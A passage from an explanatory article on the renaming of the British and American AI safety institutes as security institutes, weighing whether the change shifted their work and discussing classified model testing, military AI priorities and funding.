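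Staff and budgets are much harder to compare than published work. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, but neither government seems to have published figures on how many people worked on each type of risk before and after the renaming. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the work on alignment and crime took money from work on AI's effects on society or was funded with new money.

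Even complete figures wouldn't show that a name had caused the change. American policy had changed months before Lutnick renamed the institute. Kyle announced the British institute's new name and new tasks together, so the institute would have had to change its work even under its old name. Models also became much better at hacking and at acting on their own. A sensible institute would have studied both more closely under any name, and the Alignment Project could be a response to better models.

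The Japanese and Canadian institutes kept "safety" in their names, so they offer a possible comparison. If they also moved staff from social harms to cyberattacks in 2026, more capable AI models would be a more likely cause than the change of name. If only the British and American institutes did, the cause would more likely be their new names or their politicians, and it would be hard to tell which.

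### Secrecy and military priorities

Critics of the security frame worry more about who does the work and who can check it than about which topics are listed. Khlaaf feared that testing for defence would be superficial, which would be harder to spot if the tests were secret. The tests under Trump's June order are classified, and Britain's AI Security Institute says its research on risks is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives.

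Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If a secret test checks whether a model can attack a bank but not a water company, outside researchers can't point out the omission. They also can't tell whether a model passed because it was harmless or because the test was easy. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting details of models and software flaws in federal computer systems gives hackers a valuable target.

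Military uses of AI are also a clear priority. On 5 June 2026, three days after his order on AI and security, Trump signed a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI in national security. He told officials to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum also addresses safety in the engineering sense, requiring that any AI systems national security agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

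Khlaaf and West think talk of an arms race with China encourages officials to accept risks that they would reject in a nuclear plant or an aircraft. They also warn that this may cause harm outside the armed forces, because military standards can become precedents for civilian ones. If an army accepts a model that fails once in a hundred uses, a hospital's supplier may argue that the same model is good enough for patients.

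Defenders of the security frame can reasonably defend some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. Secrecy also predates the new names. The agreements that gave the American institute, then called a safety institute, access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024 did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Companies want to protect commercial secrets whichever term governments use. The British institute has continued to publish some of its tools, including parts of its testing software in June 2026.

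They also argue that security brings money and access. The British institute describes its funding and computing resources as substantial and says it has "priority access to top models". But it already had large sums and agreements with companies when it was called the AI Safety Institute, so the new name can't explain all of this. The argument is more plausible for the United States, where companies have agreed to tests in classified settings. A tester with a security clearance can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons, which a civilian researcher can't do.

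Companies still decide whether to give that access. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June 2026 scheme could leave gaps if large developers stay out, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. A company that takes part can also expect more probing questions about how it built and tested its model.

The new tasks didn't always come with new money, either. Trump told agencies to carry out the June order with funds they already had. The Treasury, for example, had not specifically asked Congress for 2027 funding to run its new clearinghouse for software flaws.
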